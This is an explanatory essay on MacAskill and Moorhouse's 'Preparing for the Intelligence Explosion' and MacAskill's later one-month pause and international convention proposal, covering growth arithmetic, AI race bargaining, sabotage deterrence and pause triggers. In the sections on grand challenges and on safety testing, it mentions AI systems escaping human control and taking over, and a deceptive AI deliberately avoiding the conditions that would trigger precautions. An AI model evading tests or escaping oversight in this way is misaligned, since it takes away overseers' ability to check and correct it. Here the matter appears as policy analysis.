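# MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to slow the intelligence explosion by agreement

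## Why would an intelligence explosion leave institutions short of time?

An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid growth in AI capabilities, in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that such a period could pack a century of technological progress into a decade, and that human institutions would struggle to keep up. William MacAskill is a philosopher at the University of Oxford and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Forethought, the research centre where he works on the consequences of advanced AI, published the paper in March 2025.

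Most of the paper is about what rapid change would bring and how to prepare for it. In a few paragraphs near the end, MacAskill and Moorhouse sketch three ways to slow the change, meaning to lower its peak rate or spread the same change over more years. The purpose of slowing it is to give institutions more time, and the argument that they would be short of time starts with a calculation about researchers.

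### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "AI research effort" for the research-relevant thinking done by all running AI systems, measured by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. It grows because the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many equally able "AI researchers" each year, an increase of 2,400%. The supply of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort grows 600 times faster.

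That gap has little effect on the growth of total research effort while AI does a small share of the world's research. After human parity, when AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, the total grows at close to AI's own rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one. They also think the 25-fold figure is an underestimate while current trends hold, because it counts models becoming cheaper and more numerous but not smarter.

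More effort does not buy proportionally more progress, though. Easy discoveries tend to come first, so each further advance costs more work (economists call this "fishing out"). And researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another ("stepping on toes"). MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ reflects the stepping-on-toes effect, and λ = 1 would mean no duplication. The exponent β reflects the fishing-out effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = ¾ and β = 2.4 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In the equation, technology's long-run growth rate is λ/β times that of research effort, so 4% more researchers a year yields 1.25% annual productivity growth, roughly the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse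 treat as normal.

Making progress ten times faster for ten years would require effort to rise roughly 620-fold by the end of the decade. An immediate jump to tenfold speed requires multiplying effort, S, by 10^(1/λ), or about 21.5. To hold that speed against fishing out, effort must then grow at 40% a year, ten times its current growth rate, which multiplies it by about another 29 over the decade. Without the artificial jump at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to double every year or so, or increase about a thousandfold over the decade.

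Their conservative scenario clears that bar easily. It assumes that training runs have stopped getting bigger by the time of human parity, that improvements in efficiency and in computing power for running models have slowed by about 30%, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. On the authors' calculation technology would then end the decade at around 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the normal pace. (The running text of the paper later puts the low-end increase at ten billion-fold. The paper's own table has ten million, which is what fivefold growth for ten years actually comes to, so the table is the figure to use.)

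### Can thinking alone speed up science?

An obvious objection is that research also requires people to run experiments, build equipment and wait for the results of drug trials, and more thinking does little to speed these up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress and try to estimate by how much. Suppose thinking accounts for 70% of research input, in line with labour's share of research spending, and physical labour and equipment do not grow at all. Tenfold progress then needs a starting jump in cognitive effort 3.7 times larger than before, and growth about 43% faster afterwards. They allow for another factor of ten overall and set the requirement at a 10,000-fold increase, which is a thousandth of the ten-million-fold increase in the table.

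MacAskill and Moorhouse also give reasons why the drag on progress might be weaker than it looks. The overall pace of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly even if particle physics and medicine did not advance at all. With so much AI thinking available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best experiments and learning as much as possible from the data. Firms would also have strong incentives to build more laboratories. AIs doing research could train for their work by studying one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

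How far this answers the objection depends on how much of science consists of steps that must happen one after another. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers run out of useful things to do in parallel. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then lifts productivity growth to 19.6% a year, narrowly above the 15% or so needed for a tenfold speed-up, and the model doesn't account for fishing out. They concede that on these assumptions "the case no longer seems clear", but still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. That judgement seems defensible, but it assumes that enough research can go on without waiting for physical processes. A speed-up of only three or four times is also a real possibility.

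### The software feedback loop

This arithmetic does not require AI to accelerate its own improvement, and the numbers would be larger if AI did so. In a software feedback loop, better AI software speeds up research on AI software, enough for progress to accelerate without more chips. Many inventions help their own inventors without starting such a loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier. The first successful office model, in 1959, presumably saved its maker's engineers some time in designing the next one, but the effect faded almost at once. A loop sustains itself only if each successive doubling of research effort yields at least a doubling of software performance. Past efficiency gains in various kinds of software suggest that this often happens, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. In their aggressive scenario with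 such a loop, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year for the decade after parity, a hundred-trillion-fold in all.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models complete half the time. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, that length was doubling about every seven months, and they extrapolated that within three to six years models would handle many tasks that take human experts up to a month. A seven-month doubling is a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, reported in November 2026 that the abilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder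 to measure.

These gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so a model that cannot do it is some way from replacing a researcher.

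METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the loop more directly. Its central estimate, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the difference, and METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The doubling shows that AI was already speeding up AI research noticeably within two years of the paper, but it does not by itself prove a self-sustaining loop, because a one-off boost of the photocopier kind would look the same at first.

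### Why uneven speed is the problem

Technology can speed up while much else cannot. If every process in history, including human thought, ran ten times faster, only the dates would change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happens at its real pace, but every human is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People still learn, argue and build trust at the speed of human brains, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is a rule that requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

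MacAskill and Moorhouse's most telling example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy and his advisers had 13 days to resolve it. At tenfold speed the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, the course they took would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". At threefold speed the crisis would have lasted just over four days, which is still very little time but leaves nights to sleep on a decision and time to exchange messages. The exact rate therefore matters. Slowing from ten times the normal pace to three would more than triple the time for each decision, even though the world would still be changing faster than anyone has experienced.

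In an interview about the paper on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the US Congress could work faster by running around the clock, with members in shifts. MacAskill doubted that this would come anywhere near closing the gap. He has more hope for AI advisers, but expects governments to adopt them more slowly than companies will, because of procurement and data privacy rules and because voters may not accept handing political decisions to machines.

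### What would not wait for superintelligence

Institutions would need time to deal with a series of what MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges, developments that force consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions. AI systems might escape human control and take over. New weapons could include engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones. A small group with an automated army could seize a country without relying on the loyalty of soldiers, then use the same technology to keep its values in place for a very long time. Societies would have to decide what rights, if any, to give digital minds, and who may claim the resources of space. Competition could favor whichever country or company took the least care. AI could damage public reasoning through mass persuasion or improve it through better advice. Some challenges would be ones nobody has thought of yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse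 also count opportunities as grand challenges, above all the chance to share enormous new wealth.

A sceptic can accept the whole list and still see no reason to prepare for anything except takeover by superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. The sceptic argues that a superintelligence not aligned with human aims would take over, so the other problems would no longer matter, while an aligned one could solve them better than people could. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They see limited value, for example, in preparing now for molecular nanotechnology, which would probably come late.

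Other problems would arrive before AI that could help solve them. A president or company head who already has a lot of power could seize the rest using AI that isn't yet capable enough to take over by itself from nothing. So a human power grab could come first, and the people who carried it out would then control a later superintelligence. AI that helps design bioweapons might also arrive before AI that can work out how to govern them.

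In other cases, a problem that arrives late can only be dealt with early. MacAskill and Moorhouse's best example is a bargain between the United States and China to share power and benefits whoever reaches superintelligence first. While neither side knows who will win, each has reason to prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting wealth and power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has little reason to sign. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives serve for years, so the people in charge during the fastest change may be whoever happened to hold office when it began. Early rules also tend to last. The last major treaty on outer space had been in force for nearly 60 years when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote.

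This reply works well for power grabs and for bargains made under uncertainty. It is weaker for challenges where good AI advice might arrive in time if officials were willing to use it. Slowing the intelligence explosion helps with those challenges by lengthening the period when capable AI advisers exist but the hard decisions are not yet due.

### How fast is too fast?

In the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse take no position on whether a century of progress in a decade would be worse than progress at the usual rate. They claim only that such speed would create distinctive problems, and someone who welcomed it could accept all of their advice about preparing for it.

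Speaking for himself on the podcast, MacAskill went further, saying that he expected the intelligence explosion "to be too fast" and recommended slowing it. Asked about people who campaign for faster economic growth, he said that they generally hope for 5% or 6% a year, and that none of them are asking for 50% or 100%. He would prefer about 10%, comparable to China's fastest years of development. At that rate an economy doubles in a little over seven years, living standards rise quickly, and governments have at least some experience of coping. He gave the figure in conversation, without a model behind it, so it is best read as a rough indication of scale.

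MacAskill also called a century of progress in a decade a "lowball". He expected several centuries of progress in ten years, with perhaps a full century in a single year. Wiblin suggested that at such a pace the only sensible response might be to raise the alarm and slow things down. MacAskill thought the world might slow down somewhat without any grand plan. No country went ahead with cloning humans, and China jailed the scientist He Jiankui after he produced gene-edited twins, although no world government required either outcome. Many small restrictions on AI could build up in the same way, particularly if voters grew richer and had more to lose. But MacAskill expected pressure against these restrictions to mount until many countries could build a self-replicating factory that doubled every month and one of them decided to do it.

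## What three ways of slowing it do MacAskill and Moorhouse propose?

MacAskill and Moorhouse briefly propose three ways to slow the intelligence explosion. The leading power could build a big enough lead to proceed cautiously, governments could pass rules that slow AI as a side effect, or the explosion could start earlier so that it spreads over more years. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause, pointed out that the list doesn't include one in a comment on their Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the paper. Moorhouse replied that perhaps they should have put more emphasis on pausing as an option.

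### A lead large enough to spend

The first way is for the leading power, such as the United States and its allies, to build a strong lead and use "stabilising measures" during the period of fastest change. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one only a few weeks ahead, can stop to examine a dangerous model without risking its position. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not list the measures, but longer safety testing would presumably be one.

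Every month the leader spends being cautious shrinks its lead if rivals keep going at full speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an agreement could preserve that lead. The laggards would accept staying behind, and in return the leader would commit to sharing power and benefits once it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. The leader would also agree not to use its advantage to dismantle the competition.

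Why would a leader share a prize that it will probably win outright? MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. This holds only if the last slices are worth less to the leader than the first. Suppose that value rises with the square root of a country's share. The leader's gamble is then worth 0.8 × √1 + 0.2 × √0 = 0.8, so it should prefer any guaranteed share above 0.8², or 64%. The laggard's 20% chance is worth 0.2, so it should prefer any share above 4%. Those minimums add up to 68%, which leaves 32% of the pie to bargain over. Other assumptions give very different results:

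| How value rises with share | Leader's minimum | Laggard's minimum | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of share | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| In proportion to share | 80% | 20% | Nothing |
| Square of share | 89% | 45% | No deal possible |

These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how governments value shares of a post-AGI world. Evidence about personal wealth favours a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that economists usually put people's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra wealth loses value to them, above 1, and that US federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis uses 1.4, while the square root corresponds to only 0.5. But a government that would settle for 80% of the world's future income might not accept 80% of the world's military power, particularly if it thought a rival could use the other 20% to threaten it.

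A deal could also increase the total value to be shared. If competition leads to sabotage or disaster, a smaller share of a safely managed future may be worth more than everything left after a race. Suppose a race has a 10% chance of destroying all the value, and a deal removes that chance. Even if value is proportional to share, the smallest share the leader would accept falls to 72% and the laggard's falls to 18%, leaving 10% to bargain over. This is a stronger reason to cooperate than diminishing returns, because it also applies to a government that wants as much power as it can get.

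### Would the winner keep its promise?

This arithmetic applies only before anyone has won. Afterwards, the winner has little reason to share, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for early bargains implies. Their first route therefore needs a promise that still binds the leader once the leader is strong enough to break it, and they admit that making such a promise credible is "very challenging".

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a more modest promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. Most of the usual ways of making promises believable work badly here. A public pledge puts a country's reputation at stake, but a country that dominates the world has less need of a good reputation. Making a large sacrifice up front doesn't distinguish an honest country from a dishonest one, since a country that means to crush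 its rivals has even more to gain from keeping them calm in the meantime. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and overwhelming power may change the people already there.

Collateral is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy the chips. It is hard to decide how much collateral is enough, because an amount that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country with superintelligence. An aggressive leading country might also try to take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

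MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help countries make and enforce agreements. Two countries might verifiably build a treaty's terms into their automated armies, or have "treaty bots" run by a third party enforce it. AI negotiators could look at both sides' secrets, settle on a deal and then forget everything else. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also say that AGI might make binding commitments possible, and add that countries could use them for coercion as well as cooperation.

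Patell and Guest describe severe obstacles to guarantees of this kind. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests. A rival would have to be sure both that the systems it knows about comply with the treaty and that no secret system exists. A system that complies with the treaty might still help to build a successor that doesn't, or invent a technology that soldiers could use without any AI. The laggard also needs its guarantee before the leader pulls away, when the AI that would provide it is least mature, and the leader may well have built that AI. AI seems more likely to help with monitoring and negotiation than to solve the whole problem.

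The promise might prevent a war even if it only partly reassures the rival. Patell and Guest point out that the rival may doubt that AI can deliver total dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. The rival may also expect to catch up later. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal requires more trust, because the laggard has to stop competing and rely on the leader to keep sharing wealth and influence for years, which takes continued action and not just leaving others alone.

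### A lead as a provocation

A country that is behind may race harder if it does not believe the promise. Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to reach AGI first encourages countries to cut corners on safety, and that fear of a shift in the balance of power can lead to war. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American push for a commanding lead could help start the race.

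The laggard could also attack the leader's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the central claim that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, the strong lead that MacAskill and Moorhouse want for safety would provoke an attack.

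Colbourn raised this possibility on the forum. Moorhouse asked whether it would be a bad thing, since a standoff seemed more stable than a situation that rewards striking first. Colbourn agreed, but thought a non-proliferation treaty would be far better. The threat of sabotage could itself contribute to the slowdown. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, though at the risk of military escalation.

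Whether the standoff would be stable is less clear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formal comparison with nuclear weapons. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives, so a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. With D = 100 and I = 1, winning must be worth more than 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, and more than 910 if the chance is one in ten. An arsenal that can survive an attack therefore gives both sides good reason to wait. In the model's AI race, the loser has no way to retaliate once the leader dominates, so waiting no longer means survival.

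That result assumes complete dominance, which Patell and Guest consider far from certain. It also explains why MAIM relies on sabotage before anyone has won. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this can be stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects. Disruption has precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI companies might become very hard to infiltrate or hack. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a dangerously unstable one. Wildeford doubts that the proposal would succeed in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

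The argument is a problem for the first route even if some of its details are wrong. A leader that builds its advantage first and offers to share it later will look, in the meantime, as if it is about to dominate every other country. Negotiating before the lead became large would be safer, and the leader would also find it easier then to believe that it might lose.

### Rules with other justifications

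The second route is regulation, which does not rely on a winner's generosity. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that are "sensible on their own terms" and would also lower the peak rate of development. For example, the law could require developers to test models for alignment and dangerous capabilities before release, with conditions attached to the results. It could also grant welfare rights to AI systems that have a reasonable claim to moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Legislators who don't expect an intelligence explosion could still vote for safety tests, because the tests would be useful without one.

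Requiring a test of fixed length slows development most when development is fastest, provided that work on the next model waits for the test to finish. A three-month test lengthens a twelve-month development cycle by a quarter, but it doubles a three-month cycle.

A rule that requires tests before release wouldn't stop a company from using an untested model for its own AI research, which is the work that drives a software feedback loop. The company could hold a model back for three months of tests while thousands of copies helped to design its successor. Lost sales might slow the company a little, but the research could continue. The gap between what the company had and what outsiders knew about might even widen. To slow the loop itself, a government would have to require the test before a company uses a new model for AI research, and inspectors would need a way to find out when that use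 begins.

Tests can also come too late. In the forum exchange, Colbourn objected to "if-then commitments", which are promises to take specific precautions if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. He argued that the model may already have escaped by the time anyone confirms the ability. Moorhouse conceded that simple versions could fail in this way, especially if a deceptive AI deliberately avoided triggering the condition, but said that most of the policies he had in mind were not mainly about AI takeover. That is a fair defence of testing as a way to gain time for other problems, such as new weapons, but it is less reassuring for someone whose main worry is takeover.

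In their passage on slowing, MacAskill and Moorhouse don't explain how welfare rights would slow the intelligence explosion. The most likely mechanism is that rights would make AI researchers more expensive and limit how companies could use them. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss rights to receive wages, to refuse tasks and to be turned off on request, and a company might owe all of these to each of a million AI researchers. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and companies have a commercial reason to train their systems to deny being conscious. Rights might also make AI systems harder to control, or reduce their motive to seize power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse take both possibilities seriously. Because the side effects are so uncertain, it would be better to decide on welfare rights according to whether AI systems have interests that need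 protecting, and to treat any slowing as incidental.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that both kinds of rule would probably need international agreement, because otherwise the rules could help the countries that ignored them. In discussing races to the bottom, they describe how countries with lax rules grow faster and gain influence over careful ones, and how the careful countries respond by relaxing their own rules. A country with a long lead could regulate alone for a while, since the fastest progress in the world would be happening under its laws, but only until other countries caught up.

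### Starting earlier

The third way is, counterintuitively, to start the intelligence explosion earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that a software feedback loop can continue only while software still has room to improve. If developers make some of the improvements beforehand, less room remains, and the loop reaches the limits of the available chips sooner. The change would begin earlier, last longer and be slower at its peak. People would have more time to react, and would have good AI advice for longer before they faced the hardest decisions.

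Suppose software can still improve a millionfold. If the loop makes all of that improvement, the burst consists of about 20 doublings. If developers make the first hundredfold improvement gradually, a ten-thousandfold improvement remains for the loop, or about 13 doublings. At one doubling a month, the burst would take 13 months instead of 20, but software would improve just as fast during it.

The burst becomes slower only if fewer chips are available when it happens. If computing power for running AI keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a burst that came three years earlier would have roughly a sixteenth as much. If AI software follows the same research equation as technology in general, with λ = ¾, progress at any given level of software would then start out about eight times slower, so a doubling that would have taken one month would take about eight. This is the real argument for the third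 route, and it requires the burst to start years earlier. If faster work on algorithms left the date and the number of chips unchanged, the burst would be smaller but no slower.

Starting the explosion earlier also leaves less time to prepare. An explosion might otherwise begin in six years and last for one. If it instead began in three years and lasted for three, institutions would have three years to adapt during the explosion instead of one, but they would lose three years beforehand, and the explosion would end a year sooner. Whether this is a good trade depends on how governments would use the three years beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse think few decision-makers have grasped what may be coming, which suggests that governments might waste much of that time. But slow work such as treaty-making would suffer, and alignment researchers would lose those years too.

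Colbourn called the idea "terrible and reckless" because nobody knows at what point AI begins to improve itself rapidly. A developer who meant to use up a hundredfold of the remaining improvement in a controlled way might set off a runaway loop after the first tenfold. The third route is therefore safe only if developers can tell gradual improvement from the start of such a loop. Moorhouse accepted that the thresholds are poorly understood, and concluded that developers should measure how far they have automated their own research and report the results. He also agreed that it would be reckless to make a software-driven explosion sooner or more likely by accident. Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that efforts should not go into speeding up frontier AI in general, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own example of accelerating progress in algorithms.

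By late 2026, much of this choice may no longer be available. Rendall and colleagues write that self-reinforcing progress is arguably in its early stages already, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests the same. Nobody can start the process years early if it has already begun, and a deliberate push on algorithms now would speed up any feedback loop that exists. Governments could still get the useful part of the third route, a burst of progress with fewer chips behind it, by restraining the growth of computing power. That would not reduce the time available to prepare, but it would require an agreement between rivals, whereas any company can speed up its own software alone.

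## How would a one-month pause and an international convention work?

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed a more specific agreement than any in the 2025 paper. Once AI crossed a threshold fixed in advance, the United States would pause frontier AI development for a month and host an international convention to draft treaties for the intelligence explosion. He wrote the proposal alone, and Forethought published it as a short research note, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*. In February he posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*.

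MacAskill describes the note as work in progress from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue. It is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes a summary of the plan with the warning that it is "unclear if enforcement and technical details would work in practice".

### From threshold to treaties

The first step is to define a trigger point that counts as the start of the intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would make the final decision on whether AI had reached it, using benchmarks of AI ability, AI investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines.

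The United States would commit beforehand to pausing for a month when the panel said yes. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression, such as stealing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, enough to run a copy of it). MacAskill thinks the key participants would be the United States, some European countries and China. Delegates would provide input, but he thinks the United States would probably still make the decisions, because he doubts that giving other countries more power is politically feasible. He cites the founding of the United Nations as a precedent. Membership was partly a reward for joining the war against the Axis powers, and the United States wrote almost all of the charter.

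During the month, delegates would draft treaties on matters with little or no regulation. They would decide what limits to place on further AI development, how much to invest in AI safety and how widely to share superintelligence. They would also address several of the 2025 paper's grand challenges, including new weapons, space resources, threats to democracy from automated armies and the rights of digital minds. MacAskill adds newly valuable resources on Earth, such as deuterium from seawater for fusion power, and ways to give people economic power once their labour was obsolete. If a month was too short, delegates could extend the convention. The treaties themselves might slow the explosion further, for example by restricting energy use.

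A fixed trigger is meant to solve a political problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse, in the 2025 paper, call "boiling the frog." If each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. A declared starting point would give politicians an occasion to act and think tanks a reason to prepare proposals in advance.

### Neither too early nor too late

The trigger has to come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover or another catastrophe. It also has to come while other countries can still pressure the leading country by threatening to steal its models, withhold essential equipment or, in the extreme case, retaliate with nuclear weapons. Once those threats stop working, the leading country has much less reason to bargain. But if the trigger comes too early, political leaders won't believe that an intelligence explosion is near, and AI won't yet be good enough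 to help the delegates think.

There may be no date that satisfies all of these conditions. AI that could help delegates draft ten treaties in a month could probably also do a good deal of AI research, so the intelligence explosion might be well under way before the AI's advice was good enough.

MacAskill does not say which benchmarks he would use. The 2025 paper gives one example of a trigger point, when AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers. Some evidence suggests that this was close by late 2026. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Anthropic said that its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. But coding is only part of AI research, so if AI did 80% of the coding and nothing else, it would reach the 50% threshold only if coding had taken up at least 62.5% of researchers' time (0.5 ÷ 0.8). AI also probably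 takes over the easier code first, so 80% of the code may be less than 80% of the effort.

Wiblin also points out that coding takes up less of the staff's time as AI automates it, which makes "50% of the labour" ambiguous. AI's share of the tasks researchers did in 2023 rises with every task it takes over, but its share of their current work could stay low indefinitely, because people move to whatever AI can't yet do. The most automated companies may already have passed 50% by the first measure, but probably not by the second, given how poorly models did when METR asked them to design new evaluations. An expert panel voting in December 2026 could reasonably have split, and it would have needed to choose a measure long before the vote.

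Benchmarks alone would not be enough to decide whether to pause. Wiblin says that by July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, so the most closely watched measure of progress was least informative when a decision might have depended on it. That is a good reason to let experts decide, but companies and governments that opposed a pause would then lobby hard over who sat on the panel.

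A forum reader commenting on the Forethought note worried that the triggers might fail. The explosion might never come, and governments waiting for it might neglect dangers that build up gradually. Or the panel might declare an explosion because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. The note partly answers the second worry, since MacAskill writes there that calling a convention during slow progress has no significant downside. This seems right for a first false alarm, which would waste a month, but governments would be harder to assemble a second time. The answer to the first worry is to keep regulating in the meantime, and MacAskill says the convention should not replace earlier conferences on the same subjects.

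The reader also suggested that some countries might promise more because they expected never to have to follow through. That would make signatures easier to collect, but those countries would be the most likely to back out when the panel voted.

### What a month buys

At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows by about 21% in one month (2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21). A one-month pause triggered at today's speed would postpone roughly that much progress. If progress were ten times faster when the pause began, the same pause would postpone nearly sevenfold growth.

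Developers would quickly recover some of the postponed progress. If computing power for running models keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they would finish the month with about 8% more of it, along with a month's worth of untested ideas. MacAskill does not define "frontier AI development", so the pause, like tests before release, might leave companies free to keep using AI for their own research.

A month is also very little time for diplomacy. The Marrakesh Agreement, which established the World Trade Organization and is one of the successful treaties MacAskill cites, came out of trade talks that ran from 1986 to 1994. Delegates might settle the last disputes over a finished draft in a month, but somebody would have to write the draft first. MacAskill expects this to happen, and notes that most of the work on a new country's constitution is often done well before the constitutional convention.

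If most of the work comes first, governments could simply regulate now, which MacAskill calls the most compelling alternative to his plan. He replies that delegates who met later would have better AI advice and a clearer view of what was coming, and that more people would take the problem seriously. He also thinks that a planned convention would encourage early regulation. His reply is most convincing for digital minds, because nobody yet knows what a good rule would look like, and less so for engineered pathogens, because governments already know what they want to prevent and waiting mainly adds risk.

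The plan also depends on the explosion's speed. If AI went from the threshold to superintelligence in days or weeks, delegates would gather too late. MacAskill thinks this very unlikely, and suggests that countries could agree beforehand to start the pause as soon as AI crossed the threshold. If the change took many years, ordinary politics could handle it. His best guess is that the explosion would build over several months or a few years, and the convention would suit that speed.

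### Is the American lead long enough?

MacAskill assumes that the United States will be significantly more than a month ahead of its rivals, and admits that the plan might fail otherwise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. American developers have built every model at the frontier of that index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

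Test scores make the race look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. But a gap of a few percentage points on a hard test can take months to close.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. British and American government testers then examined its hacking abilities in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

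Published estimates of the gap usually measure how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For a pause, the relevant figure is how long the laggard would need to reach the point where the leader stopped. Shortages of computing power could make that time longer than the past gap. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power overseas. Theft could make the time much shorter, since a laggard that stole the leader's model weights would already have caught up.

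So the United States could probably pause for a month without losing its lead, even if China kept going. Suppose that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months in both countries. With a seven-month lead, American models can complete tasks 3.8 times as long as Chinese models can, and a one-sided pause of a month reduces that ratio to 3.2. With a four-month lead, the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

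Extending the pause from one month to six would use up nearly all of a seven-month US lead over China, and would put the United States two months behind if its lead had been four months. An extension is therefore realistic only if China has also stopped and can prove it.

### Would the United States agree, and keep its word?

An obvious objection is that the leading country could get all the power by refusing to pause. MacAskill replies that by pausing, the United States would reduce the chance that rivals steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. Its leaders might also fear the intelligence explosion for themselves, since they hold power now and can't predict who will hold it afterwards. He also thinks leaders act partly on ideology, so they might give up a small part of enormous gains in wealth. The first reply is the strongest because it appeals to American self-interest,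 but it works only while rivals' threats are believable.

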